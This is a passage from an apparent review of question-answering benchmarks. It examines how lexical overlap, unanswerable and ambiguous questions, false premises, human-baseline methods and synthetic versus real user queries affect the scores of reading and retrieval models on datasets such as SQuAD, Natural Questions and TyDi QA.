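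With this extra training, BERT-base improved by 2.7 points on low-overlap test questions and by 1.2 on low-overlap development questions, while its scores on the other questions fell slightly. It also got the iPod question right. BERT-large improved by 2.7 points on low-overlap development questions but by only 0.5 on low-overlap test questions, and its score on the other test questions fell by 1.4.

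The synonyms may not have caused the improvement. Shinoda and colleagues also tried adding software-generated questions, which mostly had high overlap. One such set raised BERT-base's score on low-overlap test questions by 2.6 points, almost as much as the synonyms did, although it didn't help on the development questions. The experiment also changed only the training questions, not the test questions. It therefore shows that training can partly make up for low overlap, but not how much harder a question becomes when someone rewords it.

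### Rewriting questions to increase overlap

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* describes an experiment in which trained annotators took SQuAD 2.0 questions that had low overlap with the passage and rewrote them to have high overlap and the same meaning. Names and very common words did not count toward the overlap, so the annotators had to repeat the passage's ordinary vocabulary. Software checked the overlap as they worked. The resulting set, ALSQA, has 365 questions, about half of them unanswerable.

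In the main test, the model only had to decide whether the passage contained an answer. A model that treated shared words as a sign of an answer would get all the answerable questions right and all the unanswerable ones wrong. One unanswerable question asks what is "at the south border with Arizona". The passage mentions Arizona, a border and the south, but puts the Arizona border in the east. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT, after one pass through the SQuAD 2.0 training data.

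| Model | Parameters | Answerable ALSQA questions | Unanswerable ALSQA questions | Ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 14 million | 89.5% | 31.4% | 72.3% |
| Base | 110 million | 90.8% | 53.7% | 83.5% |
| Large | 355 million | 89.5% | 71.4% | 90.3% |

All three models correctly labelled about 90% of the answerable questions. The small model also labelled more than two-thirds of the unanswerable ones as answerable, which suggests that it relied heavily on shared words. The large model made this mistake less than half as often. Despite the paper's title, training for six passes through the data instead of one hardly changed these figures, though longer training helped more when the models also had to mark the answer.

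ALSQA is good evidence that matching words could mislead these models, and that larger models were harder to mislead. It is less useful for estimating how much shared wording helps on answerable questions. That would require the models' scores on the same questions before rewriting, but the comparison is between answerable and unanswerable questions that all have high overlap. Some of the rewritten questions sound unnatural, such as "By which year did full sized American cars shrink to be smaller?", and the odd wording could also affect a model.

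Rewriting questions in the opposite direction would test the claim about SQuAD more directly. The question writers for *SelQA* (2016) could see the text and tended to repeat its vocabulary, although they were told to use their own words. Annotators therefore paraphrased the questions in a separate step, using different terms. Testing one model on both versions of each question, with the passage supplied, would show how much the repeated words had helped.

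### The same question with a different text

*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) keeps the question the same and changes the passage. The dataset has two plot summaries for each of 7,680 films. Crowdworkers wrote 85,773 questions with answers from the shorter Wikipedia summaries. Two to three weeks later, mostly different workers looked for answers to the same questions in the longer IMDb summaries, which the question writers had not seen.

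The change of summary lowered the overlap considerably. On average, the longest sequence of content words that a question shared with the summary was 38% of the question's length for the summary the writer had seen and 21% for the other. Saha and colleagues then tested BiDAF, a reading model from before BERT, on questions whose answer was a span of the summary. These are its F1 scores:

| Trained on questions paired with | Tested with the summary the writer saw | Tested with the other summary |
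| --- | --- | --- |
| The summary the writer saw | 57.5 | 36.8 |
| The other summary | 45.7 | 27.6 |
| Both | 61.5 | 39.3 |

When the model had trained on the summaries the writers saw, switching it to the other summaries lowered its score by 20.7 points. Some of this drop is surely due to wording. For instance, a character gives Cole a "handgun" in one summary of *Twelve Monkeys* and a "revolver" in the other, and the question asks about a handgun.

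But the summaries also differ in content. Another question is which city James Cole lives beneath. In the shorter summary, he is a prisoner in a compound under the ruins of Philadelphia. Workers reading the longer one chose Philadelphia because he travels there, which is more a guess than an answer. Across the dataset, only 40.7% of questions have the same answer in both summaries, and workers found no answer in the longer summary for 13%. The scores in the table leave out questions without a span answer, so the two columns cover different sets of questions.

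The summaries also differ in length, with the longer ones averaging 926 words and the shorter ones 580. To test whether length caused the drop, Saha and colleagues cut the longer summaries to about the same length as the shorter ones while keeping the answer in. F1 was 4.3 points higher than with an automatic method of selecting relevant sentences, so length explains only part of the drop. In the longer summaries, the answer was also further from the people and things named in the question, 45 words away on average instead of 13. Someone who writes a question about a sentence usually takes both the answer and the clues from it, but another author may have put them in different paragraphs.

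The 20.7 points therefore combine the effects of wording, content, length and layout. A fairer estimate would use only questions that have the same answer in both summaries, with both summaries cut to the same length.

In the table, training on the summary the question writer had seen gave a higher score on questions paired with the unseen summary (36.8) than training on the unseen summary did (27.6). Saha and colleagues suggest that questions paired with the unseen summary are harder to learn from. This result is the opposite of what Clark and colleagues concluded about SQuAD, and it means that a dataset can be an easy test and still be good training material.

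### The effort writers make

Writers who see the same passage differ in how much of it they reuse. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowdworkers to write hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and collected 1,225. They recorded how long each person took and what they typed, and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as copying strings of words from the passage or always listing the correct answer first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which supports the idea that the signs reflect a habit of avoiding effort.

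Malaviya and colleagues then tried several crude methods of answering the questions. One chose among the four options largely by comparing their words with those of the passage and question, and got 42% right, against 25% for guessing. Methods like this generally did better on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts. In a manual check, these workers' questions more often required only word matching, and less often required combining several sentences, than other workers' questions did.

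The workers' habits also affected what models learned. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who copied most answered 83.8% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from workers chosen at random.

Every writer in this study saw the passage, so differences in knowledge of the answer can't explain the results. The evidence is correlational, and people who take shortcuts may also be less skilled at writing questions. But it suggests that some effects that researchers attribute to seeing the passage depend on pay and time. SQuAD's short time limit, for example, did little to encourage writers to find new wording for each question.

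Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, provide stronger evidence because they assigned writers to conditions at random. All the writers saw a passage and wrote a multiple-choice question about it. Some just submitted their question, while the others were asked to fool a reading model, with up to three attempts and a one-dollar bonus for success. The researchers collected 4,340 questions, half in each condition, and tested eight other models on them.

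| Condition | People | Average of eight models | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary writing | 89.0% | 81.6% | 7.5 points |
| Trying to fool a model | 85.7% | 67.4% | 18.3 points |

The second condition more than doubled the gap between people and models, even though writers in both conditions had the passage and the answer in front of them. Part of the increase comes from selecting questions that one model had already got wrong, since similar models are likely to fail on them too. But the result shows that questions written with the passage in view don't have to be easy. The passage's source, length and reading level had no significant effect on difficulty, so the writing procedure seems to have mattered more than the text.

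### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned question writers to see or not see the same passage. Doing so would be the most direct way to measure how much seeing the passage matters, because the topic, text, pay and instructions would stay the same. Researchers already have the necessary tools, and the study by Sugawara and colleagues shows that random assignment is practical with crowdworkers.

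An experiment to separate the effects of seeing the passage and knowing the answer would need at least three groups of writers. The first would see the passage with the answer marked. The second would learn the same fact without seeing the passage's wording, perhaps from a table or a picture. The third would see only the topic and ask something they wanted to know. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of seeing the text, and comparing the last two would show the effect of knowing the answer. A fourth group could read the passage and then write without it on the screen, which would help to distinguish priming from deliberate copying.

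Many questions from the group that sees only the topic will have no answer in the passage. If the researchers simply discard those, the remaining questions will be the ones that most resemble the passage, and the groups will look more alike than they are. One solution is to collect many questions per topic and compare only those with the same answer. The researchers should also report how many questions they discarded from each group.

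People who don't know which group a question came from should mark the answers, and each question should have the same number of reference answers. Other people should then answer all the questions, so that researchers can compare a model's low score with how hard or ambiguous people find the same question. The models should have trained either on no questions from any of the groups or on the same number from each.

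If models get about 80% of the questions right, the experiment would need roughly 3,000 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. It would need more if each writer contributed many questions. Even 3,000 questions is several times the size of TyDi QA's English test, which is one reason to be careful about its 3.4-point difference.

### Recent models

Models have improved so much that, in some tests on short passages, a question's wording can now make little difference to their scores. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among unrelated sentences and asked questions that required both. The texts were about 10,000 characters long, many times the length of a SQuAD paragraph. A model got credit only if it answered correctly and cited the lines that supported its answer. Every leading commercial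 model they tested on this task did both at least 98% of the time.

These were simple questions on ten pairs of facts, and the researchers wrote them knowing the answers. The results show that current models can reliably find and combine facts in a short text, but not how they do when a question avoids the text's wording. On a harder set of questions about news articles, Banerjee and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on whether the search step had found all the necessary evidence. If this is typical, differences in wording now probably matter more for finding a passage than for reading it.

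Researchers who want to test reading with questions that don't share words with the passage have had to write them that way on purpose. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it in different words. For example, the sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. NoLiMa therefore tests background knowledge as well as the ability to handle different wording, much like the low-overlap questions in SQuAD.

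Some evidence also suggests that overlap still affected large language models in 2025. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) covers a related task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The models mostly did better on the original sentence pairs than on paraphrased versions with less overlap. But the paper measures overlap by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and this number tends to rise with sentence length. The models also scored lower on the longer sentences, so length may partly explain the lower accuracy.

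## Questions the text may not answer

Someone who types a question into Google can't know whether any text answers it, whereas a SQuAD question writer has the paragraph in view. Wikipedia may lack the fact, the search may return the wrong page, or the question may be too vague to answer. Natural Questions and TyDi QA therefore contain unanswerable questions that nobody set out to write, while people were paid to write the ones in SQuAD 2.0.

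Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared the training data of the three datasets:

| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of paragraphs supplied | 131.3 | 41.1 | 1.0 |
| Questions with a short answer | 35.2% | 34.8% | 66.6% |
| Questions with only a paragraph as the answer | 14.7% | 5.4% | none |
| Questions with no answer | 50.1% | 59.9% | 33.4% |

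The share of unanswerable questions depends on the available text as well as on what the question writer knew. TyDi QA's question writers followed the same procedure in every language, but annotators found a paragraph that answered the question for 76% of the questions in Arabic and only 24% in Kiswahili. Clark and colleagues attribute such differences to how much Wikipedia contains in each language.

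*Know What You Don't Know* reports that only 9.5% of NewsQA's questions were unanswerable. NewsQA's writers, like TyDi QA's, hadn't read the article, but they knew from a summary what it covered, whereas TyDi QA's writers could ask about anything.

### Unanswerable questions written on purpose

SQuAD 2.0 combines questions from the original SQuAD with 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang explain that a program tested on the original dataset could assume that an answer was present. It could therefore pick the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it.

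"Know What You Don't Know", the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, asked crowdworkers to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The crowdworkers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. For example, one unanswerable question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a 1940 law mentioned in the same paragraph.

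Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of these questions. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date for another, in 20 they had used an antonym, and in 9 they had added or removed a negation. Another 19 asked for something that conflicted with the paragraph or set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. In 24, the paragraph didn't give an answer. The remaining 7 were answerable, so their labels were wrong.

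The best system tested in 2018 scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the writers had marked.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues nevertheless argued that a program needs little reasoning to spot questions written to be unanswerable. In Natural Questions, the program has to judge whether a paragraph contains all the evidence needed to answer a real question.

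### What made Natural Questions and TyDi QA harder

In 2020, Clark and colleagues described datasets like Natural Questions as "largely unsolved". If differences in wording were the main reason they were unsolved, we would expect most failures on Natural Questions to happen because systems couldn't match a question to a paragraph that used different words.

Asai and Choi examined two other sources of difficulty by giving models two things they would normally have to work out, the gold paragraph and the answer type. The answer type is whether annotators had marked a short answer, only a paragraph, or nothing. The table gives F1 on development questions. The Natural Questions model was ETC, which is designed for long documents, and the TyDi QA model was multilingual BERT.

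| Information supplied | Natural Questions, paragraph | Natural Questions, short answer | TyDi QA, paragraph | TyDi QA, short answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.8 | 57.4 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| Answer type | 84.6 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| Gold paragraph | not applicable | 62.4 | not applicable | not tested |
| Both | not applicable | 68.3 | not applicable | not tested |
| A single annotator, without this information | 73.4 | 57.5 | 79.9 | 70.1 |

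On Natural Questions, ETC's short-answer score rose by 10.9 points when it was given both the right paragraph and the answer type, and each contributed about equally. On TyDi QA, the answer type alone raised the paragraph score by 13.3 points, to within 1.4 points of the human score. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right paragraph and knowing when to abstain. The original SQuAD tests neither skill, because it supplies the paragraph and every question has an answer in it.

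A model given the answer type attempts only the questions that have an answer, so its paragraph F1 is the percentage of those questions it gets right. ETC chose an acceptable paragraph for 84.6% of the answerable development questions in Natural Questions, usually from a page with dozens of paragraphs, so differences in wording can't have been a severe obstacle to finding the answer. They may still have contributed to the trouble with abstaining, because they could lower a model's confidence that a paragraph answers the question.

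The comparison with people favors the models more than it appears to. Unlike the models, the human annotators weren't told the answer type, and in Natural Questions they often disagreed about it. Supplying it removes some of that disagreement and some of the difficulty, so a person given it would also have scored higher. The experiment is good evidence about where the models lost points, but it doesn't show that they read better than people.

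### Deciding whether there is an answer

Asai and Choi then measured how accurately models could classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. They also trained a model on the questions alone, to find out how well the wording predicted whether a question was answerable.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choosing the commoner label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
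| Model that sees only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Model that sees the question and the text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | not reported | 78.9% | 86.9% |

Giving a program the text added 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only about 10 on Natural Questions and 9 on TyDi QA. With the paragraph, a program can usually tell when a SQuAD 2.0 writer has changed a detail, but it has more trouble telling whether a long page that looks relevant answers somebody's question.

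Asai and Choi consider the 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0 surprisingly low, and suggest that its writers succeeded in making unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones. But the scores from always choosing the more common label differ across the datasets. Using the question alone improved on that baseline by 13 points on SQuAD 2.0, 14 on Natural Questions and 12 on TyDi QA. By this measure, the wording of the questions gives a similar amount of information about whether they are answerable in all three datasets.

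In Natural Questions, some of the clues come from queries that aren't proper questions. Asai and Choi looked at 50 examples that both ETC and the question-only model had classified correctly. About a third were vague or invalid, such as "bye and bye going to see the king by blind willie johnson". Others contained phrases like "which of the following" with no options given, or were requests for lists, such as the world's top ten air defence systems. A model can learn to reject such queries without reading the page.

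The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because each dataset had a different model and TyDi QA's was an early baseline. The labels also limit how high any model can score. On Natural Questions, ETC matched the labels more often than two annotators agreed, so its 82.5% partly reflects disagreement among people. TyDi QA's annotators agreed more often than its model matched their labels, which suggests that the model could still improve. On SQuAD 2.0, if 7% of the "unanswerable" labels are wrong and half of the development questions have that label, a perfect reader would score about 96.5%, not far above the 94.1% in the table.

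### Six reasons for a missing answer

To find out why some questions lacked answers, Asai and Choi studied 800 questions that every annotator had marked as unanswerable. Of these, 450 came from Natural Questions and 350 were TyDi QA questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Working with five native speakers, they searched the web for answers and sorted the questions into six categories. The examples are all from Natural Questions, and the TyDi QA figures combine the five languages.

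| Reason | Example | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual question whose answer is not in the page's paragraphs | when season 2 of *This Is Us* came out on DVD | 25% | 61% |
| The answer needs a long explanation | how a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss mountain dog | 20% | 7% |
| The answer combines several paragraphs or pages | how many Indian states have an international border | 6% | 15% |
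| The question is invalid | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 8% |
| The question has a false premise | which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 | 3% | 2% |
| Annotators missed the answer | who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | 8% | 7% |

Questions in TyDi QA and Natural Questions went unanswered for different reasons. In TyDi QA, the usual cause was a failed search. One Japanese question was how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. Google returned a page about a voice actor, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives his age as 57. In Natural Questions, the most common cause was a bad query. TyDi QA has fewer bad queries, probably because its researchers hired the writers and checked samples of their questions.

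The researchers found answers to 200 of TyDi QA's factual questions. For 110, the answer was on a different Wikipedia page from the one Google had returned, and for 44 it was elsewhere on the web. The other 46 answers were in tables or information boxes on the returned page, but TyDi QA's builders had removed most tables and boxes to keep the task focused on text. In Natural Questions, about three-quarters of the answers the researchers found were outside Wikipedia, for example on fan sites or in online shops. Many of these questions are therefore easy for anyone with the right page.

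Recognising that a page is the wrong one still tests reading. Words shared by the question and the page can make this harder, even when the question's writer never saw the page. When one user asked who sang "Angel of My Life", the search returned a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life", and the model confidently answered "Billy Joel".

About a quarter of the questions in each dataset lack an answer because of the task's rules. The answer has to come from a single paragraph, so a question that requires comparing or counting things across several paragraphs is treated as unanswerable, even if the page contains all the information. In Russian, 32% of the unanswerable questions needed several paragraphs or pages, compared with none in Telugu.

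Mislabelled questions make up only 8% of the Natural Questions sample but account for about a fifth of ETC's mistakes on it, calculated from Asai and Choi's error rates for each category. In some of these cases ETC found the correct answer but was marked wrong. All five annotators had missed the answers to the mislabelled questions, and errors are probably more common in the training data, where each question has only one annotator. In a Finnish and Russian sample from TyDi QA, experts judged 85% of "no answer" labels correct. Clark and colleagues report that in every incorrect case the annotator had overlooked an answer.

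### Ambiguity in real queries

Annotators for Natural Questions were supposed to reject ambiguous questions, but *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that many remained. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that had an answer in Natural Questions. When they found several, they wrote a separate version of the question for each. They found more than one answer for 51% of the questions in the development set and 56% in the test set.

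One user asked when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. Another asked how many sacks the American football player Clay Matthews had in his career, but two players have that name, Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event, at 39%. An unclear reference to a person or thing accounted for 23%.

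Many of these ambiguities become visible only after some research, which explains how they got past annotators who had to judge a question from its wording alone. This also fits the idea that people underspecify questions because they don't know which distinctions matter. A person who has heard of only one Clay Matthews has no reason to say which one they mean. But Min and colleagues didn't apply their procedure to SQuAD, so they can't show that questions are more ambiguous when the people writing them don't know the answer than when they do.

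The rate also depends on what counts as ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions with incompatible interpretations from questions with one interpretation and several compatible answers. One *AmbigQA* question asks who sings "What a Beautiful Name". Its two answers are the group Hillsong Live and the lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood. Both are correct, and the person asking would probably be happy with either. A stricter definition could exclude cases like this and bring the rate below one half.

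### False premises in real queries

Estimates of how often people ask questions with a false premise vary even more. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions that began with words like "who" or "what". They found that 30 rested on a presupposition that the supplied page didn't support. One asked for the stock symbol of Mars, the confectionery company, which has none because it isn't publicly traded. Another asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, and the page didn't say that anyone sells them.

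Kim and colleagues estimated that unsupported premises account for about 21% of unanswerable questions in Natural Questions. Roughly half of the dataset is unanswerable, so that is about a tenth of all its questions. A premise that the page doesn't support may still be true, which helps explain why Asai and Choi put only 3% of unanswerable questions in their false-premise category.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports that under 5% of the questions in Natural Questions have a false premise, and suggests that filtering the queries kept the number low. On a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, it found false premises in 25% of questions. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Another team had found only 10% on the same forum, because it didn't count partly wrong premises. *CREPE* reports a rate similar to the 25% for Qasper, whose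 question writers worked in the field but had read only a paper's title and abstract. General expertise may therefore do little to prevent false premises when the writer hasn't seen the text.

In 2026, some models still had difficulty deciding when not to answer. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. They also showed that methods for catching false premises tended to make models worse at answering ordinary questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked the premises of questions about cancer without any supporting text, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Since most real questions have true premises, simply answering gave the best expected results.

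### How disagreement lowers the human score

If a question is ambiguous or the evidence is incomplete, careful annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people answer each question in a small sample. When the question was where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, fourteen people marked all or part of "to the lungs", six chose a more precise phrase, such as one naming the valve and arteries, and five decided that no short answer was adequate. Four experts reviewed a sample of paragraph answers and judged 59% clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong.

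Natural Questions has five annotations for each development and test question. If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, the program must return an answer that one of them gave. Otherwise, it must abstain. Suppose that half of all annotators would accept a certain paragraph and the other half would say there is no answer. The chance that at least two of five accept it is

1 − (1/2)⁵ − 5 × (1/2)⁵ = 26/32, or about 81%.

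A program that always returns this paragraph will be right 81% of the time. A person who follows their own judgement will return it half the time and abstain half the time, and be right only 50% of the time. The program does better because it can learn from thousands of annotations what a group of annotators is likely to do. It doesn't need to understand the paragraph any better than the person does.

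Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore warn that a model can outscore a single annotator on this measure. They built a "super-annotator" from 20 people's annotations to set a higher target. It returns the most popular answer if at least eight of the 20 people gave any answer, and otherwise abstains. This raised the human score from 73.4 to 87.2 F1 for paragraphs and from 57.5 to 75.7 for short answers.

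The other datasets calculate human performance differently. Hiring enough people for a super-annotator in 11 languages would have cost too much, so Clark and colleagues compared one TyDi QA annotation with two others and called the result a "lesser" estimate. SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote over about five answers. Whether a dataset counted as solved in 2020 therefore depended partly on how its creators had measured human performance. Natural Questions would soon have counted as solved too if it had used a single annotator for this, as the original SQuAD did.

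### Scores since 2020

The best published F1 scores rose quickly after Clark and colleagues made their argument. These scores are for the full tasks, in which the program receives a whole page and may have to abstain. The systems' scores are for the test sets, except for the TyDi QA baseline, which is the score its creators published.

| | Natural Questions, paragraph | Natural Questions, short answer | TyDi QA, paragraph | TyDi QA, short answer |
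| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT baselines, 2019 and 2020 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| ReflectionNet, May 2020 | 77.2 | 64.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Poolingformer, 2021 | 79.8 | 61.6 | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| A single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 | none | none |

ReflectionNet improved partly by getting better at abstaining. In *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer*, Wang, Shou and colleagues (2020) trained one model to answer and a second to judge whether the answer was right. In one comparison on development questions, adding the second model raised precision for paragraphs from 74.0 to 79.4, while recall hardly changed. This result agrees with Asai and Choi's finding that deciding whether to answer was a large part of the problem.

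Poolingformer (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) can process 4,096 tokens at a time, while many earlier models were limited to 512. On TyDi QA, it came within 0.4 points of the human estimate for paragraphs and 2.5 points for short answers. So by 2021 "largely unsolved" was no longer a good description of TyDi QA, and it fit Natural Questions only if the goal was to match the super-annotator.

Progress is harder to follow after that. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) still names Poolingformer and ReflectionNet among the best systems on Natural Questions. LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores, lists only two models for TyDi QA, led by Llama 4 Maverick at 0.317, and seven for Natural Questions, led by Gemma 2 27B at 34.5%. These figures look far worse than the 2021 scores, but the site doesn't state whether the models received the Wikipedia page,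 could abstain or had to match an answer exactly, so the figures can't show how a 2026 model would do on the original tasks.

Even a very high score on those tasks would be hard to interpret, because a program that beat 87.2 on Natural Questions paragraphs would be predicting the five reference annotators better than the pooled judgement of 20 other people does.

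## Questions written by language models compared with those of real users

Natural Questions used real search queries and five annotators for every test question, and few organisations have the resources to do this. Many developers now have a language model write the questions instead, and researchers call the results synthetic questions. This is common in tests of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what the search returns. The developer shows a model one document at a time and asks for questions that the document answers.

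A model that writes questions about a passage can see the answers, much as SQuAD's annotators could, and it may receive similar instructions. For example, *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) prompts the model not to copy exact phrases from the document's title.

Some developers add steps that make the questions more specific. In *FormBench*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) built a search test of 55,352 questions about patents for products such as paints and medicines. They showed a model three passages that had some ingredients in common and asked it for questions that only one of the passages answered. They discarded any question that a second model matched to the wrong passage. Real users can't word their questions to rule out similar passages, because they haven't seen them.

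### Students' questions about a university

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared synthetic and real questions about one collection of documents, the web pages and PDFs of a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 synthetic questions from 165 of these documents. Kucia and Gawlik collected 322 real questions from 89 people by asking students what they had recently needed to know about their studies.

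The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical synthetic question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote questions like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?".

The model wrote every synthetic question from a source, but for 157 of the students' questions, or 49%, annotators couldn't identify a single fixed page with the answer. Some of these depended on the student's own circumstances or on live information, and others were too ambiguous. The search test therefore covers only the remaining 165 student questions, though a member of staff could have answered many of the 157.

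The next table gives the percentage of questions for which the right source was among the first five results. Two of the search methods use dense retrieval alone, and the hybrid method adds BM25. The last row gives the result of returning the five most requested pages for every question.

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
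| Dense, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| The five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | not applicable |

A developer who had only the synthetic questions would choose the hybrid method, which is the slowest and has no advantage on the students' questions. It trails dense search on the students' questions by 1.8 points, or three questions out of 165, so the three methods are effectively tied there.

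On the students' questions, none of the search methods beat a fixed list of five pages (last row), because students kept asking about the same things. The academic calendar alone was the right source for a quarter of their 165 questions. The list has an unfair advantage, since Kucia and Gawlik could choose its pages only after seeing which ones students needed. Even so, when so many questions depend on the same few pages, a score of about 53% is little evidence of how well a program searches.

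Subject matter doesn't explain the whole gap between synthetic and student questions. When Kucia and Gawlik compared questions within the same category, the students' questions were harder in six of the seven largest categories. They attribute the hybrid method's success on synthetic questions to the questions' length and many keywords, which give BM25 more to match. This is plausible, but they didn't count how many words the questions shared with the pages.

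### Queries to an encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found almost the opposite pattern in the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They took 1,000 real queries from its logs, such as "Menneskets anatomi" ("Human anatomy"). They also had GPT-5.2 write 1,000 questions from articles and an older model rewrite each one both as a keyword query and as a conversational question.

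The researchers wanted to know whether a language model should rework queries before the search. In a method called HyDE, a model invents an answer to the query, and the program looks for articles that resemble it. Producing an answer took 96 seconds on average with HyDE, compared with 37 seconds with a hybrid of BM25 and dense search.

Adding BM25, which matches words, to dense search raised coverage on real queries from 62.6% to 72.2%. Coverage is the percentage of queries for which the search returned any document. The ranges that Hussain and Nielbo report imply a gain of about 5 points on the synthetic keyword queries and less than 1 point on the conversational questions. They attribute the larger gain on real queries to users typing the names of topics, which matched articles directly, while the synthetic queries used a broader vocabulary that overlapped less with the articles. They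 didn't measure this overlap.

Their headline comparison is less convincing. They write that synthetic queries suggest a language model's help is needed in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search returned nothing. By the same measure, the share for synthetic queries was 21% to 38%, depending on the set. The figure of over 90% seems to come from the model-assisted methods' coverage, which is a different quantity.

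A comparison of two complete systems is better evidence that synthetic queries could mislead a developer. One system used HyDE for every query. The other tried hybrid search first and used a language model only if the search returned nothing. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a query with no documents received a 1.

| Queries | Average length in words | Hybrid search first | HyDE for every query |
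| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 7.0 | 4.08 | 3.94 |
| Synthetic, keywords | 6.5 | 4.47 | 4.61 |
| Synthetic, conversational | 14.4 | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| Synthetic, as first written | 21.5 | 4.56 | 4.61 |

The system that began with hybrid search did better than the other on real queries and was about a third faster, but it did worse on two of the three synthetic sets. Query length can't be the main reason, because the synthetic keyword queries were slightly shorter than the real ones. Both systems scored higher on every synthetic set than on the real queries.

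Coverage counts a query as a success even if the documents are irrelevant. When Hussain and Nielbo counted a query as a success only if the grading model rated the documents at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, hybrid search succeeded on 56.9% of real queries and HyDE on 72.5%.

### Why word matching helped different questions

In Warsaw, word matching helped only with synthetic questions, while in Denmark it helped most with real ones. The most likely reason is that encyclopedia articles are about the things people look up. Someone who types "Human anatomy" has probably typed an article's title or something close to it. A student who types "Session end date?" needs the academic calendar, but the question doesn't mention it.

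One result from Warsaw supports this explanation. Class schedules were the only large category in which search did better on the students' questions than on the synthetic ones. Kucia and Gawlik attribute this to the students' broad keywords, which easily matched the main schedule page, and to the needless complexity of the synthetic questions. A short query can therefore be easy for a search program if a page is devoted to exactly what the query names.

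The synthetic questions also differed. The Warsaw questions came straight from Gemini Notebook with its default settings. The prompt for the Danish questions prohibited hints about the answer, and two of the three sets went through a second model that could replace the article's words. The keyword version of a question about impressionism reads "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" in translation, and only "impressionism" is likely to single out the right article. The Warsaw test also required the correct source, while the Danish one accepted any document.

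Overlap with the passage therefore isn't always unusually high when a model writes the question after seeing it, or low when a person writes the question without seeing it. In both studies, though, the synthetic questions were easier overall and favoured a slower system than the real questions did.

### Ranking systems with synthetic questions

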